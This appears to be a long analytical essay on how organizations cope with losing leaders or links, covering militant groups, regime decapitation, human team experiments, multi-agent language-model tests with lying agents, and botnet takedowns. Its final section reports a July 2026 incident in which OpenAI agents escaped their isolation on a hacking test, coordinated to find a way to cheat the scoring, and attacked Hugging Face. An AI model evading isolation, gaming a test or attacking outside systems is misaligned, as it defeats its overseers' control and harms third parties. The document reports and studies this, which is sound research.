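Price and Jordan reached different conclusions about how religious groups fare after losing a leader. Price found that religious groups are 77 percent less likely to end than nationalist ones in general, but nearly five times as likely to end once they lose a leader. He thought they depended more on a leader who could interpret their beliefs. Jordan argued that religious and separatist ideas have roots in a community, which can keep them alive without any particular leader. Both may be right about different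 groups, since these datasets count both small sects and mass movements as religious.

Jordan explains resilience mainly by bureaucracy and popular support. Despite its hierarchy, a bureaucracy makes leaders easier to replace because it has rules about who takes over and staff who know how the work is done. The German command structure in Normandy had the same advantage after the bombing of La Caine.

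Islamic State shows how a group can acquire this protection. Whiteside argues that Zarqawi's death rid the movement of a controversial foreigner and pushed it to standardize succession. Its next leader was a little-known Iraqi bureaucrat, and the group began to attach authority to the office instead of the person. A later leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, died in 2019 after American forces cornered him, and the group announced a successor under a false name. None of its branches abroad withdrew allegiance, although their members did not know who the successor was.

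Price thought such cases would be rare because secret organizations have good reasons not to write things down. Jordan answered that captured documents show that al-Qaeda in Iraq kept administrative records despite the risk. Records that help a successor take over can also help an enemy find the group's other members, so bureaucracy probably protects a group better against the loss of one person than against infiltration.

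Popular support helps a group replace money and recruits as well as leaders. Israel killed two successive heads of Hamas, Ahmed Yassin and Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi, in 2004, and Hamas won the Palestinian elections two years later. The usual counterexample is Peru's Shining Path, whose insurgency declined sharply after police captured its founder, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992. Johnston and Price both cite this as a case where decapitation worked. Jordan attributes the decline mainly to a weak bureaucracy and the loss of village support, which would make Guzmán's arrest the last of several setbacks. A single case is not enough to decide between these explanations.

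### More attacks under weaker control

Removing a leader can also make a group more violent. In *The Wane of Command*, Rigterink (2020) applied Johnston's method to American drone strikes in Pakistan, comparing strikes that hit a terrorist leader with strikes that missed. Groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. The increase was statistically significant in three of the following six months, when it ranged from 48 to 70 percent.

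This seems to contradict Johnston, who found fewer attacks after successful removals. Both results could be true if attacks rise for some months and then fall, since Johnston's annual data could miss a short rise. His finding on attacks was also weaker than his finding on victory, because it appeared only after he controlled for region and type of attempt. The situations also differed, since a government fighting rebels on its own territory can send troops in after killing their leader, whereas the United States was mostly attacking from the air in a country it did not control.

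Rigterink's explanation is that leaders had been holding their members back. A leader may want fewer attacks, or different ones, than the fighters do, and after the leader's death nobody can enforce that preference. Political Science Now's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism* adds that the deaths were associated with infighting and splintering. Rigterink also found some evidence that groups attacked deliberately to show that they were still strong. Unlike a loss of control, a deliberate show of strength suggests that the group is still coherent, because somebody has to organize it.

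Drug cartels are a harder case for the theory that leaders matter. Price accepted earlier research that killing leaders doesn't disband cartels, and argued that organizations held together by money can attract a new leader more easily than those held together by beliefs. After Mexico's government began sending troops after cartels and their leaders in late 2006, murders rose steeply over the next few years, partly because factions fought over succession and territory. Warden had imagined that the members of a paralyzed cartel would instead drift away to other employers. The troops and the wars between cartels also contributed to the violence, so removing leaders can explain only part of the rise.

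### When removing a leader topples a regime

States have more ways to replace a leader than most armed groups do. In the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (2026), Anand Toprani and Dillon Prochnicki ask when killing a leader brings down the regime. They wrote in May, after Khamenei's death had failed to bring down Iran's regime. They do not address whether such killings disrupt a country's forces.

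They argue that a regime is vulnerable when three conditions hold together. The first is that authority is concentrated in the leader, so other institutions work only through that person. The second is that the officials who control the army and police are losing their reasons to defend the system, and the third is that there is no tested way to transfer power. Heavy military pressure makes the regime more vulnerable, and somebody has to be ready to exploit the opening.

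The Soviet Union met only the first condition, and only in part, when Stalin died in 1953. He had dominated the country completely, but the Communist Party and the security services kept working, and his colleagues wanted the system to survive. The regime did survive, but its policies changed a good deal. Within three years his successor had denounced him and released prisoners.

Nazi Germany is their one clear example of a regime that fell with its leader. Its army, party and SS competed for access to Hitler and had little authority apart from him, and resistance collapsed soon after he killed himself in April 1945. But Soviet troops were already fighting in central Berlin, and Germany would have surrendered within weeks whatever he did. The bomb plot of July 1944 would have been a better test if it had killed Hitler. The plotters had a replacement government and planned to use the reserve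 army to seize power.

There is only one clear success, which Toprani and Prochnicki call an extreme outlier, so nobody can tell which of the conditions mattered most. The conditions are more useful for explaining why regimes survive. Iran, for example, had spread power among several institutions and had a body to choose the next leader. The essay's pessimism fits reasonably well with Jones and Olken's results. A 13-point increase in moves toward democracy is important over many cases, but an attacker who kills one autocrat should still expect the regime to survive in some form.

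### The first hours and days

These studies show very little about coherence immediately after an attack, because almost all of them measure outcomes over years. Iran replied slowly in 2025 and quickly in 2026. That difference could decide a battle, but the two cases would look the same in data that record only whether a regime survived the year.

Price's test has a similar limit. A group whose members carry on separately, without knowing each other's plans, counts as alive, just like one that has appointed a new leader and changed its strategy. So does a group that falls silent for a year and then recovers. But a group that agrees to stop fighting and fully obeys its leaders counts as dead after two years, although laying down weapons together may take more coordination than continuing to use them.

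Rigterink's monthly figures come closer, but we can't tell from the number of attacks who ordered them. Colin Clarke, another contributor to the roundtable by Tankel and colleagues, wanted Jordan to look more closely at al-Qaeda's command and control just after strikes, to show how much the strikes had affected the pace of its operations.

In August 2009, according to War on the Rocks, a senior al-Qaeda member wrote to Osama bin Laden that he could find nobody suitable to take over operations abroad. The following April, as losses from drone strikes mounted, bin Laden's deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri ordered a halt to meetings. *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022), a systematic study of al-Qaeda's letters, concludes that the strikes reduced communication and the quality of the group's personnel, but that these effects took years of pressure and were sometimes incomplete.

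The letters show how al-Qaeda's leaders understood their problems, but a letter that took weeks to arrive cannot record what scattered members were doing in the hours after a strike. To see that, researchers would have to observe every member from the moment the leader or the communication link disappears, which is practical mainly in an experiment.

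## Experiments on human teams and AI agents with broken links or failed members

Experimenters can choose which member or link fails, and they can run the same test on teams that lose nobody. But the experiments lack realism because the teams are small and not under fire.

### Wheels and circles

In *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, Leavitt (1949) divided 100 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology into twenty groups of five. Each student had a card showing five of six symbols. Each card in a group lacked a different symbol, so only one symbol appeared on all five of the group's cards. The students had to find it by passing written notes through slots in the partitions between them. Leavitt published the results in a journal in 1951.

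Leavitt blocked some of the slots to arrange the groups in four layouts. In the wheel, four members could write only to a fifth in the center. In the circle, each member could write to two neighbors. The chain and the Y were more centralized than the circle but less centralized than the wheel. Each group solved 15 problems.

| Average per group | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
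| Fastest correct solution, in seconds | 50 | 53 | 35 | 32 |
| Fewest messages for a correct solution | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors in 15 problems | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Enjoyment of the job, out of 100 | 66 | 62 | 58 | 47 |

Members of the circle never settled on a system and kept writing until somebody had the answer, although in theory they could have beaten the wheel by swapping notes at the same time and finishing in three steps. Most of them thought better planning would help, but the five circle groups sent only 15 messages about organizing, compared with 45 in the wheel. Everyone in the wheel soon learned to send their symbols to the center and wait. When asked about a leader, 23 of the wheel's 25 members named the person in the center, although nobody had appointed one.

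One wheel group shows the danger of this arrangement. The person at its center mistook the symbols he received for answers and passed them on as answers, which confused the whole group for several problems. Members of the circle made the most errors but corrected 61 percent of them, a higher share than in any other layout. They heard from two neighbors, so they had more chances to notice mistakes.

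Leavitt didn't remove any members or links, but his puzzle is simple enough to work out what would happen. Suppose one member of the circle drops out before sending a note. The other four still form a chain and can pool their cards, but without the fifth card they can rule out only four of the six symbols, so they have a 50 percent chance of guessing right. The same is true if the wheel loses an outer member. If the wheel loses its center, the other four cannot communicate, and each has a 20 percent chance. A random loss therefore leaves the wheel with an average of 44 percent, not far below the circle, while an attacker who knows which member is the center can reduce it to 20 percent.

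### Removing the best-connected member

In *How teams adapt to exogenous shocks*, Edgerton, Cranmer and Finomore (2022) removed people from teams. They recruited 52 teams of eight students who already knew each other and had them play ten rounds of a war game against a computer. Each player had 20 troops to divide among three battlefields, and the side that won more battlefields won the round. Players could message only the three teammates whose judgment they most respected, plus anyone who had named them.

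After the fifth round, the researchers removed the best-connected player from 33 of the teams and took 20 troops from the computer to keep the sides even. Anyone who had named the removed player as a contact could pick a new one.

| | Rounds won, first half | Rounds won, second half | Messages per player, first half | Messages per player, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that lost a player | 21% | 41% | 6.2 | 6.9 |
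| Undisturbed teams | 14% | 35% | 6.5 | 7.9 |

Both groups improved with practice by almost the same amount. Removing the player clearly reduced messaging but had no statistically significant effect on winning. Well-connected players handled more of the messages, while those at the edges became more isolated. However, only 19 teams were undisturbed, and by a rough calculation from these figures, losing the player could have lowered a team's win rate by as much as 15 percentage points.

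The conditions also favored recovery. The message system kept working, the players had already practiced together, and after each round everybody could see where both sides had put their troops. The removal did not affect this shared record, so an attacker who had also blanked the screens might have done more harm.

Centralized teams sometimes cope better than decentralized ones when members leave. Edgerton and colleagues describe an experiment by Argote and colleagues in which centralized teams coordinated more efficiently when turnover was high, while decentralized teams did better when it was low. A newcomer to a centralized team may only need to learn whom to report to. This finding may not apply to an attack that kills a commander, because turnover brings in replacements and an attack does not.

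### NATO's simulations

Military researchers have mostly used a computer game called ELICIT for these experiments. Players receive pieces of information about a fictional terrorist attack and share them to work out who will attack what, where and when. In some early games with human players, flat teams did better than hierarchies.

A NATO research group later tested the idea more widely. *Coping with Degraded or Denied Environments in the C2 Approach Space* (Bernier, Chan and colleagues, 2013) combined six sets of simulations, three of them based on ELICIT. They compared up to five styles of command, from units that hardly cooperate to an "edge" style in which everyone shares information and the right to make decisions. Each set tested its simulated forces under up to 100 combinations of difficulties, such as slow networks and distrust between members, and scored each force by the share of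 combinations in which it succeeded.

The more networked styles scored higher, apparently because they shared more information to begin with and were still sharing more after the disruption. Difficult conditions pushed every style away from its normal pattern of communication by similar amounts.

The only clear predictor of a force's score was how widely it distributed decision rights. Sending messages more often did not help after accounting for the other factors. This fits the case for command by intent, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only 21 combinations of style and simulation.

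The score also combines all the difficulties, so it doesn't show how much harm a lost link does compared with a missing member. None of the simulations changed who had the right to decide, so they could not show what happens when a commander dies and nobody is sure who is in charge. NATO SAS-085, the group's final report, counts the simulations and a set of case studies as substantial validation of its model, which seems to overstate the evidence. Manso, one of the contributors, had also found in *N2C2M2 Validation using abELICIT* (2012), where software played the members, that a middle style called "coordinated" achieved the most for the effort, rather than the most networked style.

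### Silence, random answers and lies

Researchers can test teams of AI agents far more cheaply than teams of people. In most of these tests, several language-model agents answer the same question, read each other's answers, revise their own, and then vote. The results depend heavily on what a failed agent does.

Suppose ten agents vote on a question with a very large number of possible answers. Each agent has a 60 percent chance of failing, and those that work are always right. The answer with the most votes wins, and a tie counts as a failure for the group.

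| What the failed agents do | Comparable attack | Chance that the team is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fall silent | Killing members or cutting them off completely | 99% |
| Give random answers | None, mostly accidental faults | 95% |
| All give the same wrong answer | Corruption | 17% |

Silent agents hardly matter here because one working agent is enough. Random answers do little harm because they rarely match, so two working agents can outvote eight broken ones. Agents that all give the same false answer do much more harm, because they win the vote unless at least six agents are working. Broken links between agents do no harm as long as each agent can still send in its vote, because none needs the others to find the answer.

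The four published experiments below compare teams that have few links with teams that have many. None stops an agent partway through a task or cuts a link it was using. They therefore give some evidence about isolation, but not about how a team adjusts to losing links.

### Random failures

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, tested teams of 10 to 20 agents on mathematics, chess and general multiple-choice questions. The agents discussed each question over three rounds and took a majority vote. In every round, each agent had a set probability of giving a random answer, which the researchers raised in steps from zero to 100 percent. They measured resilience as:

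resilience = average accuracy over all failure rates ÷ accuracy with no failures

A team that never got worse would score 1, and one whose accuracy fell in a straight line to zero would score 0.5. Because the measure is relative, an inaccurate team can still score well. One ten-agent chess team got only 41 percent of its questions right but had a resilience of 0.81.

Adding agents or links generally helped. On the mathematics questions, the researchers' own designs scored 0.81 with 10 agents and 10 links, and 0.86 with 20 agents and 40 links. When two teams had the same number of agents and links, the one with a hierarchical layout was more resilient than the one built around a single center. Huang and colleagues had also found hierarchies the most resilient in their 2024 work on faulty agents. But a hierarchy was not necessarily the best layout, because Zhou and colleagues' program for designing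 networks produced a layout in which every agent had the same number of links.

The agents' instructions seem to have mattered more than the layout of their network. In mathematics, with 10 agents and 10 links, an earlier method that improved only the instructions and used a randomly chosen network scored 0.79. An earlier method that improved only the network scored 0.49, though it also left some agents unconnected. The new instructions told agents to look for valid points in their neighbors' answers and to be wary of misleading ones.

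These failures were also unusually mild. An agent that gave a random answer in one round could work normally in the next, so the failures resembled radio static more than the death of a member. They occurred independently, whereas a real attacker would try to make them coincide.

### Misleading members

Zheng and colleagues went further in November 2025, testing groups of seven agents in which as many as six were "malicious". The agents answered ten school mathematics problems and ten questions that tested whether a model could judge what was safe to answer. When six agents were malicious and all seven were linked to one another, average accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 63 percent before discussion to 81 percent after it.

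This result is less impressive than it sounds because the "malicious" agents were an older, weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with no instructions to deceive anybody. If six of the seven agents had really been giving wrong answers, the starting accuracy could not have been above 14 percent. The researchers had also picked questions that the stronger model usually got right and the weaker one often got wrong. So the experiment mostly shows that one good agent can help six weaker ones that are trying to answer correctly.

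Its results on position are more useful. In a star, the outcome on the safety questions depended on where the single stronger agent sat:

- With the stronger agent in the center, average accuracy rose from 34 to 94 percent.
- With a weaker agent in the center, it rose only from 23 to 34 percent.

The layout and the number of weak agents were the same both times. A center can spread corrections as efficiently as mistakes, so an attacker gains much more from corrupting the center than from corrupting an outer member.

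In May 2026 Lee and colleagues tested teams with agents that lied. Most of the teams had four strong agents, two weaker but honest ones, and one that gave wrong answers while claiming complete confidence. They compared two ways for agents to decide whom to believe. In the method Zheng and colleagues proposed, agents adopt answers from neighbors who report higher confidence than their own. In the new method, each agent grades its neighbors' answers itself, discards up to three that it rates below its own, and then revises its answer. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy before and after six rounds in teams where every agent could communicate with every other.

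| Questions | Liars | Trusting stated confidence | Checking the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition mathematics problems | 1 of 7 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | 1 of 7 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | 1 of 7 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025, a harder contest | 3 of 7 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Checking the answers prevented most of the damage, but a seven-agent team then needs 91 language-model calls per question, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

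Even with checking, the strong agents in all four tests did slightly worse after talking to the others. On the HMMT problems they had perfect scores before the discussion, so an attacker who cut every link would have prevented the drop. The Allies faced the same conflict between isolation and corruption before the Normandy landings, but as attackers. A team that suspects it has false members can protect itself by ignoring messages, but only if its members can do the work alone.

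Agents can also judge each other by their records. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) tested teams of two honest agents and three that inserted subtle errors. A coordinator gave more weight to agents whose earlier contributions had led to good answers. In one test on school mathematics, with six random links among the agents, this weighting raised accuracy from 65 to 75.5 percent. It helped in nearly every setting, but accuracy on research questions fell by 7 points in one.

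But the method relies on a coordinator that everyone trusts and a separate model that judges the team's answers. Ebrahimi and colleagues assume that nobody attacks either one. In a real conflict, the method would protect the team against false members but make it depend on central components that an enemy could attack.

### Copies that cannot communicate

One possible advantage of AI agents over isolated officers is that their colleagues may be exact copies of them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies Schelling's idea of focal points to language models. In its opening example, two agents that cannot communicate must each choose a number between 1 and 100. The paper is about coordination among different models, so it doesn't directly test copies of one model, which should find the task easier.

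How much easier depends on how predictable the model is, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model picks its most likely number 60 percent of the time and each of ten others 4 percent of the time. Two copies will match 38 percent of the time, and ten copies will all match less than 1 percent of the time. If each copy always picks the most likely number, they will always match.

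This works only if the copies have the same information. Agents with different instructions, roles or views of a task may find different options obvious, even when they run the same model. Copies that have spent a week on separate jobs are no longer in identical situations.

Isolated agents sometimes need to make different choices rather than matching ones. Suppose ten isolated copies each have to choose one of ten repairs. If they all choose the same one, nine repairs are left undone. If they choose at random, they will cover six or seven on average. Numbering the agents and the repairs beforehand solves the problem, but this plan becomes outdated when the list of repairs changes.

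An opponent with access to the same model could run it to predict what the isolated copies will choose. The copies are also likely to all fall for the same decoy. Relying on a single drone caused the same kind of common-mode failure in the battalion example.

### Projects with divided work

Nearly all these AI tests use questions that one agent could answer alone. The members are interchangeable, and voting makes up for the ones that fail. Long projects usually divide the work, so each member has something the others lack, as Leavitt's students did with their cards.

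Suppose ten agents each build one part of a program over twenty days, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing permanently on any given day. The chance that all ten last to the end is about 13 percent. If they were all answering the same question, losing one or two would hardly matter. When an agent building the program fails, however, the others have to notice which part has stopped, find out how far it had got and agree on who takes over. A shared record would make this much easier, but the question-answering tests don't measure any of these steps.

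Mistakes also last longer in a project than in a series of separate mathematics problems, because one faulty part can spoil whatever other agents build on it. Checking is harder too when nobody can yet tell whether the finished program will work. Lee and colleagues say they did not test longer exchanges, the use of tools, or larger or changing networks.

The scores also don't distinguish persistence from coordination. Ten agents that answered separately and never read each other's messages could do very well on most of these questions and would score as fully resilient.

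The human experiments have a similar weakness, although the people in them did need each other. Guetzkow and Simon's follow-up to Leavitt's work, *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, describes the design as leaving out the complexities of large groups. In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) criticize AI tests for the same reason, because two to ten agents with assigned roles can't show how thousands would organize themselves.

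A better experiment would give agents parts that have to fit together, stop the coordinator or cut the links halfway through, and then change what the finished product has to do. Researchers could measure how long the agents took to notice and whether they all switched to the same new plan. They would also need comparison teams that lost nobody, to account for the effect of practice. Edgerton's students won nearly twice as often after losing their best-connected player because they had learned the game.

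## Police operations against botnets

Botnets are far larger than the teams in these experiments. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software (malware) and control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. Each infected computer, called a bot, regularly checks for instructions, which may be to steal bank passwords, send junk email or help flood a website with traffic. When police and security companies break up a botnet, they can often count the bots that remain, whereas an air force can rarely count the enemy soldiers who remain after an attack.

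The bots belong to innocent people in many countries, so police can't easily clean them one at a time. There are far fewer command servers, the computers that issue the instructions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* puts the Emotet botnet at about 1.6 million infected computers, and WeLiveSecurity (2021) reports some 700 command servers. That is about one server for every 2,300 infected computers.

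### Central servers and peer-to-peer control

In the simplest botnet, every bot contacts the same few servers, as in Baran's star, so losing those servers cuts off every bot. Police can seize the servers or have the hosting company switch them off. They can also redirect the bots, which often find their server by looking up a domain name. If police take over the name, they can point it at their own computer, a technique called sinkholing. That computer sends the bots no criminal orders and records which machines make contact, so that internet providers can warn the owners.

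In a peer-to-peer botnet, the bots pass instructions to one another, so there is no single server to seize. Defenders have to interfere with the links between bots. For example, they can corrupt the network by adding false members that gradually displace the real ones, which isolates the bots from one another.

### GameOver Zeus, 2014

GameOver Zeus was a peer-to-peer botnet that stole bank passwords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* gives an estimated size of 500,000 to 1 million computers and losses of more than $100 million. In late May 2014, with permission from an American court, authorities and companies in more than ten countries began redirecting the bots to substitute servers when they requested instructions.

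About six weeks later, the U.S. Department of Justice reported in *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* that all or nearly all active bots were communicating only with the substitute server. By then, owners and internet providers had cleaned 31 percent of the infected computers. Cutting off the criminals' control therefore worked much faster than cleaning the infected computers.

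The operation also cut off the servers used by Cryptolocker, malware that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. Without those servers, it could not encrypt the files on newly infected computers.

Prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with helping to run GameOver Zeus, but the people behind it still had their code and skills. On July 10, after a quiet month, researchers found junk email carrying a new version. According to Krebs on Security (2014), it shared about 90 percent of the original's code but had lost the peer-to-peer system. Dell SecureWorks, which had helped with the takedown, found that it used central servers instead. The company took over one of the new version's domain names and counted 177 infected machines in twelve hours. The count probably missed some machines, but even ten times as many would have been well under 1 percent of the old botnet.

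The operators also used other botnets. One sent the infected emails, and another, which a different group rented out, hosted the command servers. An attacker who looks only at the target network can easily miss this support.

### Emotet, 2021

Emotet installed other criminals' malware for a fee, including ransomware. Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced on January 27, 2021 that investigators had taken control of its servers from the inside. They replaced the malware on some servers with a police file, which infected computers downloaded as a routine update. The file cut each computer off from Emotet's operators but did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed. As in the attack on Viasat's modems, whoever captured the channel used to manage every member could disable them all.

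In April, police software removed Emotet from the infected machines, according to Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021). The operators therefore could not recover the old network by setting up new servers and had to infect computers again.

Emotet came back on November 14, almost ten months after the takedown, with help from another botnet, TrickBot. *Emotet Redux* (2022), from Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, reports that the command servers were running in November, but the number of bots hardly grew until mid-January. By early March 2022 the researchers had counted about 130,000 bots, compared with 1.6 million in the months before the takedown. The later count covers a period less than half as long, but the number of bots active each day was also lower than before the takedown.

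The new Emotet had a simpler structure too. In the old one, some infected computers had relayed traffic for others. The researchers found no sign of this in the new one, but thought the relays might return once the botnet was bigger. GameOver Zeus had also come back in a more centralized form. Criminals rebuilding in a hurry after a takedown may choose whatever design is quickest to set up, even if it is more centralized.

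### Operation Endgame, 2024 to 2026

Since May 2024, police in Europe and North America have attacked malware services in repeated waves called Operation Endgame. Fortune (2024) reports that in the first wave they arrested four suspects, took down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 domain names. heise online's *Operation Endgame 3* reports that they took down 1,025 servers in November 2025.

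The lists of targets show that some malware survived earlier operations. In August 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* announced that Qakbot had infected more than 700,000 computers and that authorities were deleting it from victims' machines. Qakbot was a target again in May 2025, as Riehle notes in *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*. Police and companies disrupted StealC, which steals passwords, in June 2026, according to *Europol, Microsoft, And Industry Partners Recover 27 Million Stolen Credentials* (Witts, 2026). Five months later, StealC was a target again in an action against 235 servers, according to *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (Zorz, 2026).

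Counts of seized servers mainly measure how much work the police did. Judging the effect requires knowing how many infected computers the criminals still controlled a month later, and the announcements seldom include that number. A second raid on StealC doesn't necessarily mean the first one failed. The police may have expected the operators to rebuild and planned to keep hitting them, much as the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise.

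Simultaneously disrupting services that can support one another deprives each of some of the help it would need to rebuild. TrickBot, for example, had helped Emotet recover in 2021 and was among the targets in May 2025. This approach is a version of Warden's parallel attack in which other criminal businesses take the role of repair crews. The June 2026 action also froze more than 41 million euros in cryptocurrency, which operators may find harder to replace than a server.

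### Sality, 2026

On August 31, 2026, the security company CrowdStrike and its partners cut off Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that had been running since 2003. Sality had no single essential hub, but it depended on a group of them. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that each bot kept a list of well-connected members through which instructions spread. Sality accepted newcomers without checking who they were, so the defenders could join the network and replace the real contacts on those lists with their own machines.

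Sality's bots checked the operator's digital signature on new software, but the botnet protected its membership much less well than its orders. Defenders who could not forge the signature could still isolate the bots. Signatures are enough in the Byzantine generals problem only because the generals already know who belongs to the group and can reach one another.

The operation proved, as CrowdStrike says, that peer-to-peer botnets are not invincible, but Sality was an old and much reduced target. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) puts its peak at up to a million machines, and only a little over 15,000 remained at the end. Its operator had no practical way to update how the bots communicated, so they still used a design about twenty years old. Even so, a CrowdStrike researcher called the operation the company's most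 complex botnet takeover, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

The operation did not disable malware that Sality had already installed. For eight years, Sality had mostly installed a program that detects when the victim copies a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with one belonging to the operator. The program apparently needs no new orders, so it may still be diverting payments to the operator from machines the operator can no longer command. The authorities announced no arrests, and three months is too short to tell whether the operator will build another botnet.

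### How long the effects last

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) measured what happened to three malware operations after takedowns in late 2015. It used a year of download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week.

The results differed widely. Dridex, whose traffic the authorities redirected for 60 days, grew during the operation and kept growing until the end of February. Dorkbot also lost servers, and its network activity dropped sharply but soon recovered. Upatre's activity fell steeply for several weeks after Russian police acted against the people behind Dyre, the malware that Upatre usually installed.

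Dridex may have grown because its operators expected the takedown. Police had arrested one of them that August, so the others had time to prepare backup servers. But the study measured how widely each kind of malware was spreading, not whether criminals could still command the machines they had already infected. Dridex could have lost many of its bots while infecting new ones. The study also covered only three cases and had no similar malware left untouched for comparison, so it is hard to tell which changes the takedowns caused.

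Ife and colleagues also summarize an earlier study by Edwards and colleagues, who modeled the junk email coming from internet providers before and after several takedowns. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, but the effects lasted longer when police seized equipment.

A more detailed study, *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), covers websites that let customers pay to flood a victim with traffic. These sites are not botnets, although some use them. In December 2022, authorities seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 of the largest sites, about half of those then operating. The study found that more than half of the seized sites came back, typically after one day, but with 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent for about six weeks at most. A second wave of 13 seizures in May 2023 had almost no effect on the number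 of attacks.

Some of the researchers had helped the police choose targets, but their findings are not very favorable to the operation. The seizures would have looked almost useless if the researchers had counted only the sites that were back online, so a site's quick return can be misleading.

| Target | What the operators had to replace | Time until return | Size on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-for-hire sites, 2022 | Web addresses | About a day, for over half of them | 80–90% fewer visitors |
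| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Nearly all the bots | About six weeks | 177 bots seen in 12 hours |
| Emotet, 2021 | Servers and bots | Almost ten months | About 130,000 bots after four more months |
| Sality, 2026 | Nearly all the bots | Unknown | Unknown |

Recovery seems to take longer when the operators have to find new members as well as a new center. They can set up a new web address in a day, but need months to infect a million computers again. However, the table compares very different businesses, and Emotet's operators may have stayed away for other reasons, such as fear of arrest.

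### Bots and AI agents

An ordinary bot has no purpose of its own, so it can't choose a new task after losing contact with its controllers. It keeps trying to reach them and may continue its last task. In this respect it is like a military unit that has pre-delegated authority but doesn't know its commander's intent. Most isolated bots therefore sit idle or repeat one kind of harm until somebody cleans the infected computer.

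An AI agent with a goal can decide what to do next if its coordinator disappears. It might finish its own part of the work, look for other agents or take over the coordinator's job. The nearly complete success against GameOver Zeus is therefore weak evidence that removing coordinators would stop a group of such agents.

In a collective of capable agents, any survivor might also be able to rebuild the network. Botnets came back because people outside the network still had the code and the skills, and arresting those people might have prevented it. Cutting off 99 percent of a botnet leaves its operators with very little, but if 1 percent of the agents in a collective remain in contact, they may be able to do everything the operators did.

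However, agents usually need more computing resources than bots. A bot can run unnoticed on an old home computer, while a capable AI model needs expensive hardware or access to a company that runs it. An agent that loses access to its model stops working, whatever its goal.

The botnet weaknesses that probably carry over best to AI collectives are those that come from sharing a channel. Emotet's bots all trusted the same source of updates, so police could cut them all off with one file. AI agents that rely on one shared record or message service run a similar risk. Unlike Emotet's bots, they might notice a suspicious instruction, but they might also believe a well-written forgery.

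Defenders would also find it harder to tell whether an attack on agents had worked. Isolated bots keep contacting the defenders' machines automatically, which is how CrowdStrike can count Sality's remaining infections. An agent that has lost its coordinator has no need to contact anyone, so its silence could mean that it has stopped or that it is still working.

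## A collective of AI agents in July 2026 and the loss of its coordinators

An accident at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gives some evidence of how capable members respond to losing a coordinator, which botnets can't. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents formed an unplanned collective, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

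OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant each agent to work alone. The agents got around their isolation and began to communicate through an improvised message board. Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among these 198. The agents were looking for a way to cheat that would work on any task, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

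The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They picked 100 messages at random and could trace 99 to an agent in their set.

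The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to search and summarize it. These agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators took a long time to notice. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and the investigators warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents in the incident coordinated. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". The investigators also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. Where they could check their estimates, most were within a minute, but the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and could remove confidential details from the report. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the accounts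 of individual agents.

### How the agents organized themselves

The founder of the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. At about 23:00 UTC on July 8, it posted a request for help with its impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of July 13, the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They had other channels too, but OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95 percent of the unauthorized messages on the internal service that hosted it.

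Each agent had a budget that limited how long it could work. About ten hours after the founder's first message, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived and asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent a file of findings and explained what was still unsolved, and the newcomer took over the research. The founder kept running for a while, so this was an orderly handover rather than a sudden loss.

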